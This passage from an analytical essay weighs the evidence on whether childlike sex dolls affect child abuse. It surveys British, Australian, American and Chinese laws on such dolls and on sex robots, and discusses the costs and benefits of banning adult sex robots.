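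They say that nobody has tested whether dolls lead to contact abuse. Even the link between images and contact abuse is uncertain. Official records typically show that fewer than 7 percent of image offenders go on to commit a contact offence, but offenders' own reports suggest that the true figure could be much higher.

Brown and Shelling nevertheless conclude that it is "reasonable to assume" that dolls could make abuse more likely, while noting that there is no evidence of therapeutic benefit. Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, object that this treats two untested ideas differently. The objection is fair. A government body may have good reason to worry more about one kind of mistake than the other, but that is a policy judgement, not a finding about dolls. The Australian Federal Police's press release *46-year-old Queensland man sentenced for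 possessing child-like sex dolls* blurs this distinction by saying that the Institute's research "has found" that using these dolls may lead to escalation.

### What owners report

Harper and Lievesley believe theirs was the first empirical study of people who own childlike dolls. They used online forums to recruit 85 men who owned at least one such doll and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll. The men answered an anonymous survey. Some also read five descriptions of child abuse and rated, from 1 to 7, how aroused they would be, how likely they would be to do the same, and how much they would enjoy it.

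| Measure | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Overall interest in abuse (average, 1 to 7) | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| Expected arousal | 2.61 | 3.94 |
| Intention to do the same | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Expected enjoyment | 2.37 | 3.16 |
| Reported sexual contact with a child under 16 | 15 of 74 | 16 of 102 |
| Reported non-consensual sex | 10 of 74 | 8 of 101 |
| Reported obtaining or viewing abuse images | 36 of 74 | 63 of 101 |

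Owners gave lower ratings on average for all three questions, though the difference in expected enjoyment was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The groups did not differ significantly in any of the offences they reported. Slightly more owners reported contact offences and fewer reported using images, but these differences could easily be due to chance. A sample this small could also miss a real difference of ten percentage points.

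The lower ratings are weak evidence that dolls protect children. Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners completed that part of the survey, and the researchers knew of no work linking scores on this scale to offending. Owners also had a reason to look harmless, because legislators were considering whether to ban their dolls. Even if every answer was honest, the men who bought dolls may already have been less inclined to abuse a child. The questions about offences covered everything since the age of 18, so the survey did not distinguish offences committed before a man bought a doll from those committed afterwards.

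In a simple comparison with non-owners, owners expected slightly less enjoyment from abuse, and the two groups reported objectifying people about equally. When Harper and Lievesley considered 20 characteristics at once, owners instead expected more enjoyment and reported objectifying people more. This second result deserves little weight, because each additional point of expected enjoyment appeared to multiply the odds of being an owner by 63, and numbers that extreme usually mean that an analysis has too many characteristics for too few people.

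The survey does bear on Danaher's dispute with Moen and Sterri about the character of people who use a substitute to leave children alone. Danaher replies that most of the likely users are not paedophiles, citing estimates that around 5 percent of the general population are. But the relevant proportion is the one among buyers. Of the 84 owners who answered the survey's question about attraction to children, 79 reported some. The true proportion may be lower, since the researchers recruited partly through forums for people with this attraction and did not define "child". Still, Moen and Sterri's argument may apply to many more users than Danaher supposes. Danaher also replies that the user's character depends on whether the device encourages abuse, but nobody has the evidence this reply needs.

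Owners rarely volunteered preventing abuse as a reason for using their dolls. When asked what they used them for besides sex and emotional closeness, only one of the 85 mentioned it, and 17 mentioned photography and art. Some may have thought their answers about sex already covered it.

In another survey, described in Desbuleux and Fuss's review, doll users attracted to children said they masturbated less and used less pornography after they started using a doll. Some said they had also become less interested in real children. The same researchers interviewed people affected by bans on childlike dolls, most of them in Germany. Only a few had given up their dolls, and a minority said the ban had increased their risk of offending by taking away an alternative. These people may be right about themselves, but they are relying on memory to judge how they have changed, and they want the law to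 change.

### What police and court records show

Police and court records are more alarming. Chatterjee, in *Child sex dolls and robots*, reports that British border officials intercepted 123 childlike dolls in just over a year. Prosecutors charged seven people with importing them, six of whom also faced allegations involving abuse images. One man had pleaded guilty to possessing or creating more than 34,000 such images.

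These figures suggest that a doll can be a useful warning sign for investigators. They don't show that six in seven buyers use abuse images, because we know almost nothing about the people who ordered most of the intercepted dolls. Police may also have been more likely to charge someone after searching his home and finding images, in which case most buyers with no other offences would be missing from the records.

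Richards, Miles and Elias (2025), in *Sexual offending with child-like sex dolls in Australia*, examined 14 court cases. Most of the offenders were men with no previous convictions who had a diagnosis of paedophilic disorder or other deviant sexual interests. Most also possessed abuse images, and some cases involved contact abuse. Richards and her colleagues conclude that most of these men were already committing image offences. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the doll starts the offending, although a doll could still make an existing offender worse.

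The survey and the records differ partly because they cover different people. An online forum attracts men who are willing to discuss their dolls anonymously, while court records include only people the authorities have caught, so neither source shows how a typical owner behaves.

A link between childlike dolls and other offences might justify a ban even if the dolls do not cause those offences. Danaher describes, without endorsing, the argument that possession of a doll is easier to prove than abuse, so banning possession would let the police intervene early. A reviewer of his article objected that if every burglar had a tattoo, nobody would think this a reason to ban tattoos. Danaher answers that tattoos have no obvious connection with burglary, whereas a childlike doll and child abuse both involve a sexual interest in children or childlike things. That connection justifies more suspicion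 of a doll's owner than of someone with a tattoo, but it is a stronger reason to investigate the owner than to convict them.

### Whether a trial could settle the question

Researchers could test how the devices affect offending by recruiting men already in treatment, randomly giving some of them a device, and comparing how many in each group later offended. Danaher expects such research to fail because psychologists and medical researchers often run studies that are too small, publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and report findings that nobody can repeat. People still disagree about the effects of pornography after decades of research, and he expects the same here. But if psychology is this unreliable, he should also be less confident in the experiments on anger that he uses to argue that substitutes don't work.

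More specifically, he worries that most people attracted to children stay hidden. Many seek treatment only after an arrest, and researchers have to rely on what these people admit. Many child abusers are not paedophiles, so a treatment that worked for paedophiles would prevent only some abuse. There are also ethical obstacles, most obviously that a trial might make some participants more dangerous to children, who have not agreed to bear that risk.

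A standard sample-size calculation supports Danaher's pessimism about contact abuse. If 7 percent of patients would otherwise commit a recorded contact offence and the device halved this figure, researchers would need about 630 men in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The use of abuse images is much more common among patients, so it would be easier to study. If a device reduced the share of patients who used them from 60 to 40 percent, fewer than 100 men in each group would be enough. Such a result would matter in its own right because making these images requires the abuse of real children, but it would depend largely on patients reporting their use honestly.

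Danaher accepts that someone could in good conscience favour a trial anyway. He would want researchers to register their studies in advance, publish every result, refuse money from the industry, keep track of each device, and have a plan for stopping the trial and preventing the devices from spreading. Desbuleux and Fuss similarly suggest studying dolls under close supervision within existing treatment programmes, which would need a special licence wherever possession is illegal. They warn that bans will hinder this research. Danaher's pessimism could be partly self-fulfilling, since a ban without an exception for research would make it harder to find out whether the devices prevent abuse.

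### From uncertainty to restriction

In *How Should we Regulate Child Sex Robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), a summary of his article, Danaher suggests that his pessimism about testing may be a reason to favour restriction. He starts with a moral case for a ban that only a large benefit could outweigh, and that case stands if nobody is likely to establish such a benefit.

But a benefit can be real even if nobody can measure it. If a device would have stopped a man from abusing a child, banning it harms that child even if no trial could have detected the effect. Danaher could reply that the devices might equally cause abuse that nobody could measure. The unknown effects on children would then favour neither side, and the moral objection would decide the matter.

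That reply will persuade only people who think the immorality of using a childlike device is a reason to ban it. Someone who accepts only the harm principle has to weigh two unproven effects on children and decide which mistake would be worse. Even for a legal moralist, fairly modest evidence that the devices protect children might outweigh Danaher's initial argument for restriction, which he calls "quite a weak one" in the summary.

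His argument is also more persuasive against publicly funding trials than against allowing them. A state could ban the sale and private ownership of childlike devices and still license a small, closely supervised study. The prevention hypothesis is no reason to let anyone buy a device without supervision.

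## What governments have prohibited and why

Lawmakers in Britain, Australia and the United States have banned childlike devices, or tried to, without waiting for a trial of the prevention hypothesis. They have had to tell the public what the bans are for, and their explanations show which reasons persuade lawmakers.

What a prosecutor has to prove is often better evidence of a law's real basis than what its supporters said about it. A politician may talk about protecting children, for example, while voting for an offence that requires proof only that an object is obscene.

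### Britain's import prosecutions

British prosecutors have used a Victorian customs law against people who import childlike sex dolls. Section 42 of the Customs Consolidation Act 1876 bans importing indecent or obscene prints, paintings, photographs, books and "any other indecent or obscene articles". It doesn't mention children or dolls, but the last phrase is broad enough to cover a childlike doll.

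Chatterjee describes an early case, *R v Dobson* (2017), in which border officials at East Midlands Airport found a doll resembling a child aged between four and six. It had come from Hong Kong, and the seller had labelled it a mannequin. The court sentenced the buyer to two years for importing the doll and eight months for three counts of making and possessing indecent images of children. The longer sentence for the doll is surprising, since such images usually record the abuse of a real child. The difference may reflect how the courts treat smuggling more than how bad the judge thought each act was.

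In the same year, a court jailed a former school governor and churchwarden for 16 months for importing a doll from China, according to LBC's *Child-like sexual abuse dolls could be banned under new draft law*. Investigators found two more dolls at his home. When a defence lawyer argued in one case that such dolls were not obscene, the judge replied that any right-thinking person would think they were. This standard is close to Devlin's test for immorality, which relied on the reactions of ordinary people, and it did not require anyone to show that the doll had made a child less safe.

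The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance *Sex Dolls* lists three offences that may apply to childlike dolls: importing one, selling or distributing one, and sending one by post. The Independent's *Hundreds of child sex dolls seized at UK borders, sparking legal crackdown* gives the maximum sentences as seven years, five years and one year respectively. Simply possessing a doll is not an offence. In a CPS announcement, the service's director of legal services explained the policy by citing the public interest in "deterring those who sustain the market".

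The argument for deterring the market comes from the law on abuse images, and it doesn't easily apply to dolls. Buying abuse images harms children because someone must abuse a child to make more of them. Dolls can be made without abusing a child, so deterring the market protects children only if the dolls endanger them in some other way, for example by making their users more likely to offend.

The customs law also applies only at the border. Chatterjee examined whether other British statutes covered a doll made or kept at home, and found none that clearly did. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and realistic computer-made equivalents. A 2009 offence covers other pornographic images of children, including cartoons, but a solid object is not obviously an "image". Obscenity law covers "articles", a term that fits a doll better, but its main offence is publishing them.

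She proposed new offences based on harm. It would be a crime to make, distribute or possess a doll modelled on a real child. If the doll represented no real child, the law would restrict its distribution, on the grounds that circulating such objects helps make abuse seem normal, but making one for private use would not be a crime. That exception follows from the harm principle, though few politicians would want to defend it in public.

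### The British bill

Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, introduced the Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill in 2026 as a private member's bill to make possessing such dolls a crime. On 4 September the government announced its support in *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* (2026), which says that anyone who makes, sells or owns one could go to prison for up to five years. The bill would also allow the authorities to seize the dolls, according to its long title in UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026).

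The bill passed its second reading on the same day, and LBC's *Ban on child-like sex dolls a step closer after first vote* reports that there was no debate. A committee considered it on 21 October. On 5 November UK Parliament still listed it as being in the House of Commons, so it had not yet gone through the House of Lords or become law.

Wilson gave several reasons for the bill. She told LBC that anyone who uses one of these dolls "quite clearly presents a danger to children". This claim goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown whether the dolls make users more dangerous, less dangerous or neither. She also called the dolls vile and said they disgusted her.

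Her best reason concerns policing. If officers find a man with abuse images, they can prosecute him, and a conviction puts him on the sex offenders register. If they find only a doll, she told LBC, they cannot track him. This resembles the argument for early intervention that Danaher describes, and it doesn't assume that dolls cause abuse. But a law based on it would punish some owners who would never have hurt anyone, so the law needs a further reason to treat ownership as a crime.

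Among the charities that supported the bill, the children's charity NSPCC said that using the dolls could desensitise adults and that there was no comprehensive evidence that the dolls prevent offences. Barnardo's, another children's charity, said the bill sent a message that sexualising children in any form is unacceptable. CEASE, which campaigns against sexual exploitation, praised the government for "listening to the evidence". The NSPCC described the evidence more accurately than CEASE, because it presented desensitisation only as a possibility.

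If a good trial showed that supervised use of a doll protected children, the NSPCC would lose one of its reasons for a ban, but Barnardo's could keep its view unchanged. The Commons passed the second reading without debate, so no MP had to say at that stage which kind of reason the ban depended on.

### Australia

South Australia passed its own ban in 2019. The bill banned people from producing, distributing or possessing childlike dolls. The state's Attorney-General told the lower house that it dealt with a troubling part of the child exploitation material industry (Parliament of South Australia, *Criminal Law Consolidation (Child-Like Sex Dolls Prohibition) Amendment Bill*, 2019). The lower house agreed to the bill without amendment on 24 September (Parliament of South Australia, 2019).

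The bill added dolls to the definition of "child exploitation material", the category that covers abuse images, rather than creating a separate offence for them. This put an object that somebody may have designed from imagination in the same class as a photograph of a crime. That makes sense if both express the same contempt for children or feed the same sexual interest in them, but less sense if the law against images exists mainly to protect the children who appear in them.

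Connie Bonaros, who introduced the bill, told the upper house that there was "absolutely no evidence" of any therapeutic benefit in preventing abuse, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2019). She added that legislators needed to stay ahead of changes in technology. Nobody had demonstrated a benefit, but nobody had properly looked for one, so the lack of evidence counted for little. Her second point amounts to an argument for precaution, that a legislature may act on a suspicion because waiting for proof could harm children more than a mistaken ban would harm anyone else.

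Australian law now bans importing, possessing, advertising or posting these dolls, as Bonaros noted in the Parliament of South Australia's *Child Exploitation Material* (2025). *Safeguarding*, by the British training company SSS Learning, gives maximum sentences of ten years for importing a doll and fifteen for possessing one. If those figures are right, an Australian owner faces up to three times the sentence the British bill would allow.

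In October 2025, Bonaros asked about a possible loophole after journalists reported that online marketplaces were offering doll torsos and heads separately. The minister answered that the state's definition already included part of a doll, but he promised to check (Parliament of South Australia). Wilson's bill would also cover a doll that resembles "any part of a child", because some British buyers order the pieces separately and assemble them.

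Banning doll parts as well as whole dolls closes an obvious gap, but it makes the offence harder to apply. Chatterjee observed that the apparent age of a doll should be easier to judge than that of a person in a photograph, because a doll has a height and a weight. A jury has much less evidence of apparent age when it sees only a separate head or limb, and a similar part could come from a small adult doll.

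### American attempts

In June 2018, the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots (CREEPER) Act, which would have banned the sale and transport of childlike devices. The bill died in the Senate. House members introduced a similar bill, the JUSTICE Act, in 2019, but neither chamber voted on it, according to *Legal resistance to sex robots*, an article from the early 2020s that the legal scholar Gary Marchant co-wrote. That article is also the source for most of the American cases below.

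The JUSTICE Act included a finding that childlike dolls and robots "cause the exploitation, objectification, abuse, and rape of minors". Findings in a bill are its authors' factual claims, which Congress uses to show courts why it acted. Marchant and his co-author point out that there is little evidence for or against this claim.

Their own article shows how easily weak evidence can seem stronger when it is repeated. It cites a news report that 85 percent of the men who had imported dolls into Britain also had child pornography. The figure seems to come from a small and unusual group of seven buyers, six of whom faced charges over both the dolls and the pornography.

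The JUSTICE Act's definition was also a problem. It applied to dolls "with features that resemble those of, a minor", and a minor can be 17. Nobody can reliably tell a doll of a 17-year-old from a doll of a short 19-year-old, so sellers of adult dolls could not be sure they were obeying the law. They would have no such doubt about a doll that resembles a small child.

Some states went further than the federal bills by banning possession. Tennessee's law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, forbids people to possess, import or distribute childlike dolls. Marchant and his co-author give the maximum sentence as five years and say that nobody had challenged the law in court when they wrote. Florida and Kentucky considered similar bills.

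American customs officers may already be able to seize sex robots under the Tariff Act of 1930, which covers obscene or immoral goods. A separate criminal statute allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of importing obscene material. Like the British law of 1876, these statutes depend on what the object is, not on any harm it does.

### What the Constitution allows for childlike devices

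In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show minors in sexual situations, including computer-generated images made without any child. The government argued that such images encouraged abuse. The Court answered that the causal link between the images and actual abuse was "contingent and indirect", and held that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

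If a childlike doll counts as expression, the same reasoning could invalidate a ban on it. A legislature would have to show a much stronger link between the doll and abuse than anyone has found. Marchant and his co-author think physical contact might make using a device more like real abuse than viewing a picture is, but they call this a close question that no court has decided. Even if a device is more disturbing than a picture, it may not be more likely to cause a crime.

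Obscenity is another possible ground for a ban, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Alex Levy, who called the CREEPER Act "plainly" unconstitutional, argued that a doll doesn't necessarily depict sexual conduct, since a doll standing in a box isn't engaged in any. She also objected that the bill made no exception for dolls with serious value.

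The Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a man for possessing obscene material in his home, although states could still ban its sale. Marchant and his co-author conclude that state bans on possessing childlike devices would almost certainly fail. This seems too confident, because the Court allowed states to punish private possession of child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), and a state would ask for a similar exception for dolls. The state would have difficulty getting one, since the Court justified the *Osborne* exception by the need to protect children abused in the trade.

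A state could also argue that a doll isn't expression, because its owner uses it rather than receiving a message from it, as a reader does from a book. The First Amendment doesn't protect every object that resembles something. If a court agreed, *Ashcroft* and *Stanley* would matter much less, and the state would mainly have to defend the ban against a claim of private sexual liberty.

In American courts, a ban on childlike devices could be easier to defend on grounds of legal moralism than on the harm principle, though the harm principle may be more respectable in a speech. If legislators argue that the devices lead to the abuse of children, a court may ask for evidence, and there is hardly any, whereas arguing that the devices are obscene requires no evidence of harm.

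### What it allows for adult devices

Alabama has an openly moralistic ban. A 1998 law forbids selling any device "designed or marketed as useful for the stimulation of human genital organs". Lawmakers probably had vibrators in mind, but the words arguably cover every sex robot on sale. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2004 because the state had an interest in public morality, and Alabama's Supreme Court later upheld it too. States with such laws have defended them as a way to discourage sexual gratification unrelated to procreation. On that reasoning, a sex robot is wrong for the same reason as masturbation, and few writers who want to restrict sex robots would accept that.

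The main constitutional obstacle to a ban on adult sex robots is *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). The Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which had allowed such laws. It called sexual conduct "the most private human conduct", but said its ruling did not cover injury, coercion, minors, prostitution or conduct in public.

A man who uses an ordinary adult robot alone at home does none of these things, so *Lawrence* seems to protect him. One could reasonably object that the men in *Lawrence* had a claim to choose each other, while a robot's owner has nobody to choose. But the same is true of most sex toys, and a federal appeals court relied on *Lawrence* in 2008 to strike down a Texas ban on selling them. The court held that a state cannot control what people do at home merely because it morally opposes a kind of consensual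 private intimacy.

Two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about bans on selling sex toys. They disagreed about whether public morality is still a good enough reason to ban sales after *Lawrence*, and whether a right to use a device at home means much if nobody may sell one. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, a state's power to ban the sale of adult robots may depend on which court hears the case, but its power to punish their private use looks much weaker.

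*Lawrence* may not be secure. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority said the ruling did not cast doubt on its other privacy decisions, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should reconsider *Lawrence*. A state that wanted to ban adult robots might test whether the Court would still uphold it.

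A state could also try to defend its ban under the exception for injury by arguing that sex robots harm women as a group, but it would need evidence about users that nobody has collected. Marchant and his co-author mention a practical problem with a general ban. A household robot may one day clean, keep its owner company and also have a sexual function, so officials would have to decide when it counts as a sex robot.

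### Whether bans fade

Marchant and his co-author predict that the courts would eventually overturn American bans on sex robots, or the police would stop enforcing them, as happened with earlier laws that prohibited unusual sexual practices to protect public morality. Sixteen states still made interracial marriage a crime when the Supreme Court ended such laws in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), and laws against gay sex and bans on same-sex marriage fell in later decades. Alabama's police rarely enforce its law against selling sex toys.

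The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner explained why unenforced laws stay on the books. Hardly anyone is prosecuted, so there is little pressure to repeal them, and any politician who tries will meet fierce resistance. But as the Court observed in *Lawrence*, such laws still condemn the people who break them, even those who are never prosecuted.

This history is a good reason to expect a ban on ordinary adult robots to weaken. It is a poorer guide to bans on childlike devices, although Marchant and his co-author apply it to those too. Their examples are prohibitions that collapsed, most of which concerned consenting adults. Posner himself made a partial exception for laws against rape and the sexual abuse of children, which the authorities do enforce.

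British law on sexual images of children has steadily expanded beyond material that requires a real child. Parliament banned taking and distributing indecent photographs in 1978 and possessing them in 1988. It added realistic computer-made pictures in 1994 and other images, including cartoons, in 2009. In 2026 the government described new offences covering abuse material made with AI. A ban on child sex dolls would extend the law further in the same direction.

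Enforcement may be weak even if the law stays strict. Police can intercept a parcel, but they have little chance of finding a doll in a cupboard unless they are already searching the house. Few of the owners Desbuleux and Fuss interviewed had obeyed a ban. A possession offence would therefore mostly add a charge against people the police suspect of something else, which is roughly how Wilson expects it to work.

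### China's draft rules on humanoid robots

In early December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed rules for humanoid robots. The draft would limit "excessive emotional companionship" and require the user's active consent to intimate physical contact (Langley, *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots*). The robots would also have to remind people regularly that they are not human and have a way to switch off their emotional mode at once, according to UNN's *China wants to ban robots from making people fall in love* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

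The rules were still a draft, and the ministry had asked for public comment. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* says that they would be the country's first mandatory national standards on robot ethics and that several large Chinese robot makers helped write them.

These rules concern the user's consent. Philosophers who worry about consent and sex robots usually ask whether the robot can consent, or what it means for a man to ignore its simulated refusal. The ministry instead asks whether the robot might touch someone who doesn't want it to. That is a sensible worry about a care robot that undresses and washes a frail woman who cannot easily push it away. It matters less for a man who has bought a sex robot and starts the contact himself, since he has already agreed to it. The consent rule would not stop him from using a robot that simulates refusal.

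The limit on emotional dependence could affect sex robots more, if the final rules cover them. Makers increasingly sell memory and companionship along with the body, and regular reminders that the robot is a machine would make it a less convincing partner. Those reminders could also be good for a user who had begun to lose touch with his friends.

The ministry's stated reason is that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten human dignity and people's physical and mental well-being. Similar restrictions on chatbots took effect in July 2026. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı* reports that they bar people under 18 from virtual partners. It adds that the new draft would protect some companionship by requiring makers to keep companion and safety functions for older people available without a paywall. UNN reports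 that the chatbot rules also aimed to stop dependence on AI from replacing real relationships and family formation.

This is paternalism, where the state restricts something for the good of the person who wants it. Mill would have objected to the state forbidding an adult to love a machine. He might have objected less to a rule for manufacturers, because a company that designs a robot to make lonely customers dependent is doing something to them that they may not realise.

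### The reasons side by side

| Law or proposal | Device | What it restricts | Status and maximum sentence | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British customs, obscenity and postal laws | Obscene articles, including childlike dolls | Import, sale, distribution and posting | In force; seven years for import, five for sale or distribution, one for posting | Deterring the people who sustain the market |
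| British bill of 2026 | Childlike dolls and parts of them | Making, sale and possession | In the Commons on 5 November 2026; five years | Protecting children and helping police to disrupt offenders |
| Australian laws | Childlike dolls; in South Australia, also parts | Import, possession, advertising and posting; in South Australia, also production | In force; reportedly fifteen years for possession and ten for import | The dolls belong with child exploitation material and have no proven benefit |
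| CREEPER Act, United States | Childlike devices | Sale and transport | Passed the House in 2018 and died in the Senate | A claimed link with the abuse of minors |
| Alabama law of 1998 | Any device sold for genital stimulation | Sale | Upheld by the courts, rarely enforced | Public morality |
| Chinese draft of 2026 | Humanoid robots | Encouraging dependence, and intimate contact without the user's consent | Draft | The user's dignity and well-being |

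No lawmaker discussed here claims that the device itself is a victim. They justify all the laws on childlike devices as protecting real children, even where the offence requires no proof of danger to any child. Politicians may accept the harm principle and believe the devices are dangerous. They may equally find the devices intolerable and give the reason that other people are least likely to dispute. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because they are willing to assert a danger without much evidence.

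The laws also fit Danaher's argument poorly, although it supports several of them. He objects to what the user does and to the character it reveals, but these measures restrict making, moving, selling or owning an object, and none makes the sexual act an offence. Under the British bill, a collector who never touched his childlike doll would be as guilty as a man who used it every day. The measures also don't single out adult robots that simulate refusal, which Danaher would restrict for much the same reasons as childlike ones.

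## What a ban would cost and how to weigh it

None of the reasons that lawmakers gave for banning childlike devices concerned what users would lose, and few people would want them to. With ordinary adult robots the loss is harder to ignore, but someone could argue that it is too small to matter:

1. The less a ban costs people, the less justification it needs.
2. A ban on sex robots would have no welfare cost, because hardly anyone owns one and those who do could easily use something else.
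3. So a ban on sex robots needs very little justification.

There is some sense in this. For years, airlines made passengers switch off their phones during take-off on thin evidence that phones could interfere with the instruments, and most people put up with it because it was a small inconvenience. But a ban needs a reason in its favour even if it does no harm. A law against wearing odd socks, for example, would be a bad law even though it would leave everyone about as well off as before.

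Supporters of a ban lose one reason for it if robots can't be victims, and opponents lose one reason against it if it wouldn't reduce users' well-being. Both could be true, but neither would settle whether to ban sex robots, because the robots may harm people other than their users, and bans have drawbacks besides lost well-being.

The small number of owners is also a poor reason to dismiss the burden of a ban. It keeps the total loss small, but it equally limits the harm a ban could prevent, and each owner might still lose a lot.

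### What adults might gain

The most obvious benefit is pleasure. Neil McArthur argues that more sex would make many people happier. Mizrak (2024), in *The Ethical Design of Sex Robots*, repeats his figure that, for the average person, going from sex once a month to at least once a week brings as much extra happiness as a $50,000 rise in salary. But this may be because happier people have more sex. In a study published in 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this by asking some couples, chosen at random, to double how often they had sex. Those couples became no happier, perhaps because sex on instruction is less fun.

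This research concerns sex between people. McArthur also cites a study in which sex with a partner had psychological benefits that masturbation did not. Mizrak infers that sex with a robot could be better for the user than masturbation, even if it is worse than sex with a partner. That follows only if the robot provides whatever makes sex with a partner better. A robot might provide the physical exertion, but it can't give its user the knowledge that another person wanted to have sex with them.

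David Levy expects robots to offer love as well. He predicted that by 2050 they would be indistinguishable from people and in some ways better spouses. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thinks robots could satisfy men who pay for sex because they want variety, want to avoid complications or lack success elsewhere. Makers could also program a robot to dote on its owner. The devices on sale in 2026 are a long way from this, so today's users would lose much less from a ban than Levy's prediction suggests, though future users could lose more.

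McArthur's argument about companionship depends less on prediction. Some people have little chance of finding a partner however hard they try. China has many more men than women, and a gay man in a small, hostile town may put himself in danger by looking for someone. Averaging the loss from a ban across all users would hide the larger loss to these people, who have the fewest alternatives.

Campaigners reply that the benefit is an illusion. In a statement quoted in Discover's *A Call to Ban Sex Robots*, the Campaign Against Sex Robots said that empathy can develop only through mutual relationships, and that the robots would reduce it. If so, a lonely user might end up lonelier, and a ban would help him. This could well be true of a shy man of 20 who stops trying to meet people, but it is less convincing for a widower of 85 who was married for fifty years.

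### Disabled and older people

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker argues that society should make sex robots available to older people with disabilities. She holds that sexuality is closely tied to capabilities central to human life, such as forming bonds and feeling a range of emotions, and that respecting people's dignity requires helping them keep these capabilities at a basic level.

Bendel (2020), in *Care Robots with Sexual Assistance Functions*, notes that nursing home residents have sexual needs but little privacy, and may be unable to find a partner or to have sex without help. Yet he doubts that current sex robots suit them. The devices are heavily sexualised and designed mainly for men, and few are easy for a frail person to use. He also expects many residents, relatives and staff to object.

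Bendel's alternative is to give sexual functions to care robots, the machines that already lift patients or fetch things in some test settings. A robotic arm could hand someone a sex toy, hold it in place and clean it afterwards, an idea he takes from the psychologist Nicola Döring. A patient who can't use her hands wouldn't have to ask a nurse or her daughter for help. But a robotic arm isn't humanlike, so it isn't a sex robot. The argument from disability therefore supports access to some kind of device, and a carefully written ban on humanlike ones could still allow that.

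Human specialists can also help, in some places by offering sexual counselling or physical closeness. Mizrak objects that such services are scarce and that a human helper may abuse a vulnerable client. She cites the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who thinks robots would be safer partly because someone can monitor them constantly. But a monitored robot would record its user's intimate moments, and Bendel warns that criminals could use such records for blackmail.

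Doctors and therapists are divided over whether to recommend sex robots to patients. *The Attitudes of Therapists and Physicians on the Use of Sex Robots* surveyed 72 of them, and a third rejected any use for their patients. Half could imagine recommending a robot to someone whose social anxiety prevented a sex life, and the same share could imagine it for someone without a partner who wanted to avoid prostitution and casual sex. Only 19 percent could imagine it for patients who wanted to improve a sexual relationship. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether the robots help. *The Potential Use of Sex Robots in Adults with Autistic Spectrum Disorders* likewise makes only a theoretical case, and mentions isolation and violence as risks.

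The effects of care robots without sexual functions seem to depend heavily on the setting. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and found that the same robot could relieve loneliness or worsen it. If a nursing home buys robots so that it can employ fewer carers, residents lose human contact. During a pandemic, when nobody may visit, a robot doesn't replace any human contact. The review also describes a worry that people with dementia may misunderstand what a robot is. Two of the surveyed therapists suggested sex robots for older people and patients with dementia, but a patient who believed that the robot was her late husband could not properly decide whether she wanted it.

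### What people could use instead

How much users would lose from a ban depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Sex toys are cheap and, according to the Foundation for Responsible Robotics report *Our Sexual Future with Robots* (2017), easy to buy in many countries. Bendel observes that sex toys have been shifting from copies of body parts to more abstract shapes, which suggests that many buyers don't need a human form.

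FRR points out that makers of sex robots want them to offer intimacy, companionship and conversation as well as sexual gratification. An owner who cares mostly about conversation could use a chatbot instead, and one who cares about the body could buy a doll if the ban didn't cover dolls. Someone who wants both in one object would lose more, though he could still use a chatbot through a speaker next to a doll.

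These substitutes make it more likely that a ban would take little from users, but less likely that it would do much good. Suppose a man gives up his robot and gets nearly everything he wanted from a doll and a chatbot. He loses little. But if using the robot was leading him to think of women as always available, using the doll and the chatbot may have the same effect. A ban prevents harm only if the substitute is less harmful than the robot, and the more closely it resembles the robot, the less likely that is.

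A sex robot that could cure its owner's loneliness could probably also change how he treats other people, for better or worse. One too crude to change him much would probably not comfort him much either. A robot might still do great harm and give no benefit, or the reverse, but critics and defenders need evidence for either claim.

### Costs that remain if users lose nothing

Even with perfect substitutes, somebody has to enforce the ban. In The Irish Times' *Philosophers on the ‘intriguing ethics’ of sex robots*, Danaher and McArthur oppose total prohibition because it would probably fail, as other prohibitions have, and because it ignores possible benefits and underestimates the cost of policing. If users lose nothing, the possible benefits no longer count against a ban, but the other two reasons still do.

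Danaher was less worried about enforcement in 2014, when he was discussing only childlike robots and those that simulate refusal. He responded to the objection that a ban on use would require surveillance of people's homes by saying that sex robots would probably connect to the internet, so monitoring them might not be impractical, and that people may care less about privacy than they used to. He admitted that this may not be a good thing. Surveillance that is easy for the police could still invade people's privacy, because someone who lets an app record his heart rate has not agreed to let a detective know when he has sex.

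A ban can also add to stigma. Kate Devlin writes in her Goldsmiths article that a lack of openness about sex has caused great anguish for centuries. Some stigma would exist without a ban. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* describes older people who felt ashamed of having even a non-sexual robot at home because it suggested they needed care. A criminal law would make shame worse for an owner who has done nothing wrong. Supporters of a ban may welcome the stigma for robots that simulate refusal, since they want the law to condemn what the user does.

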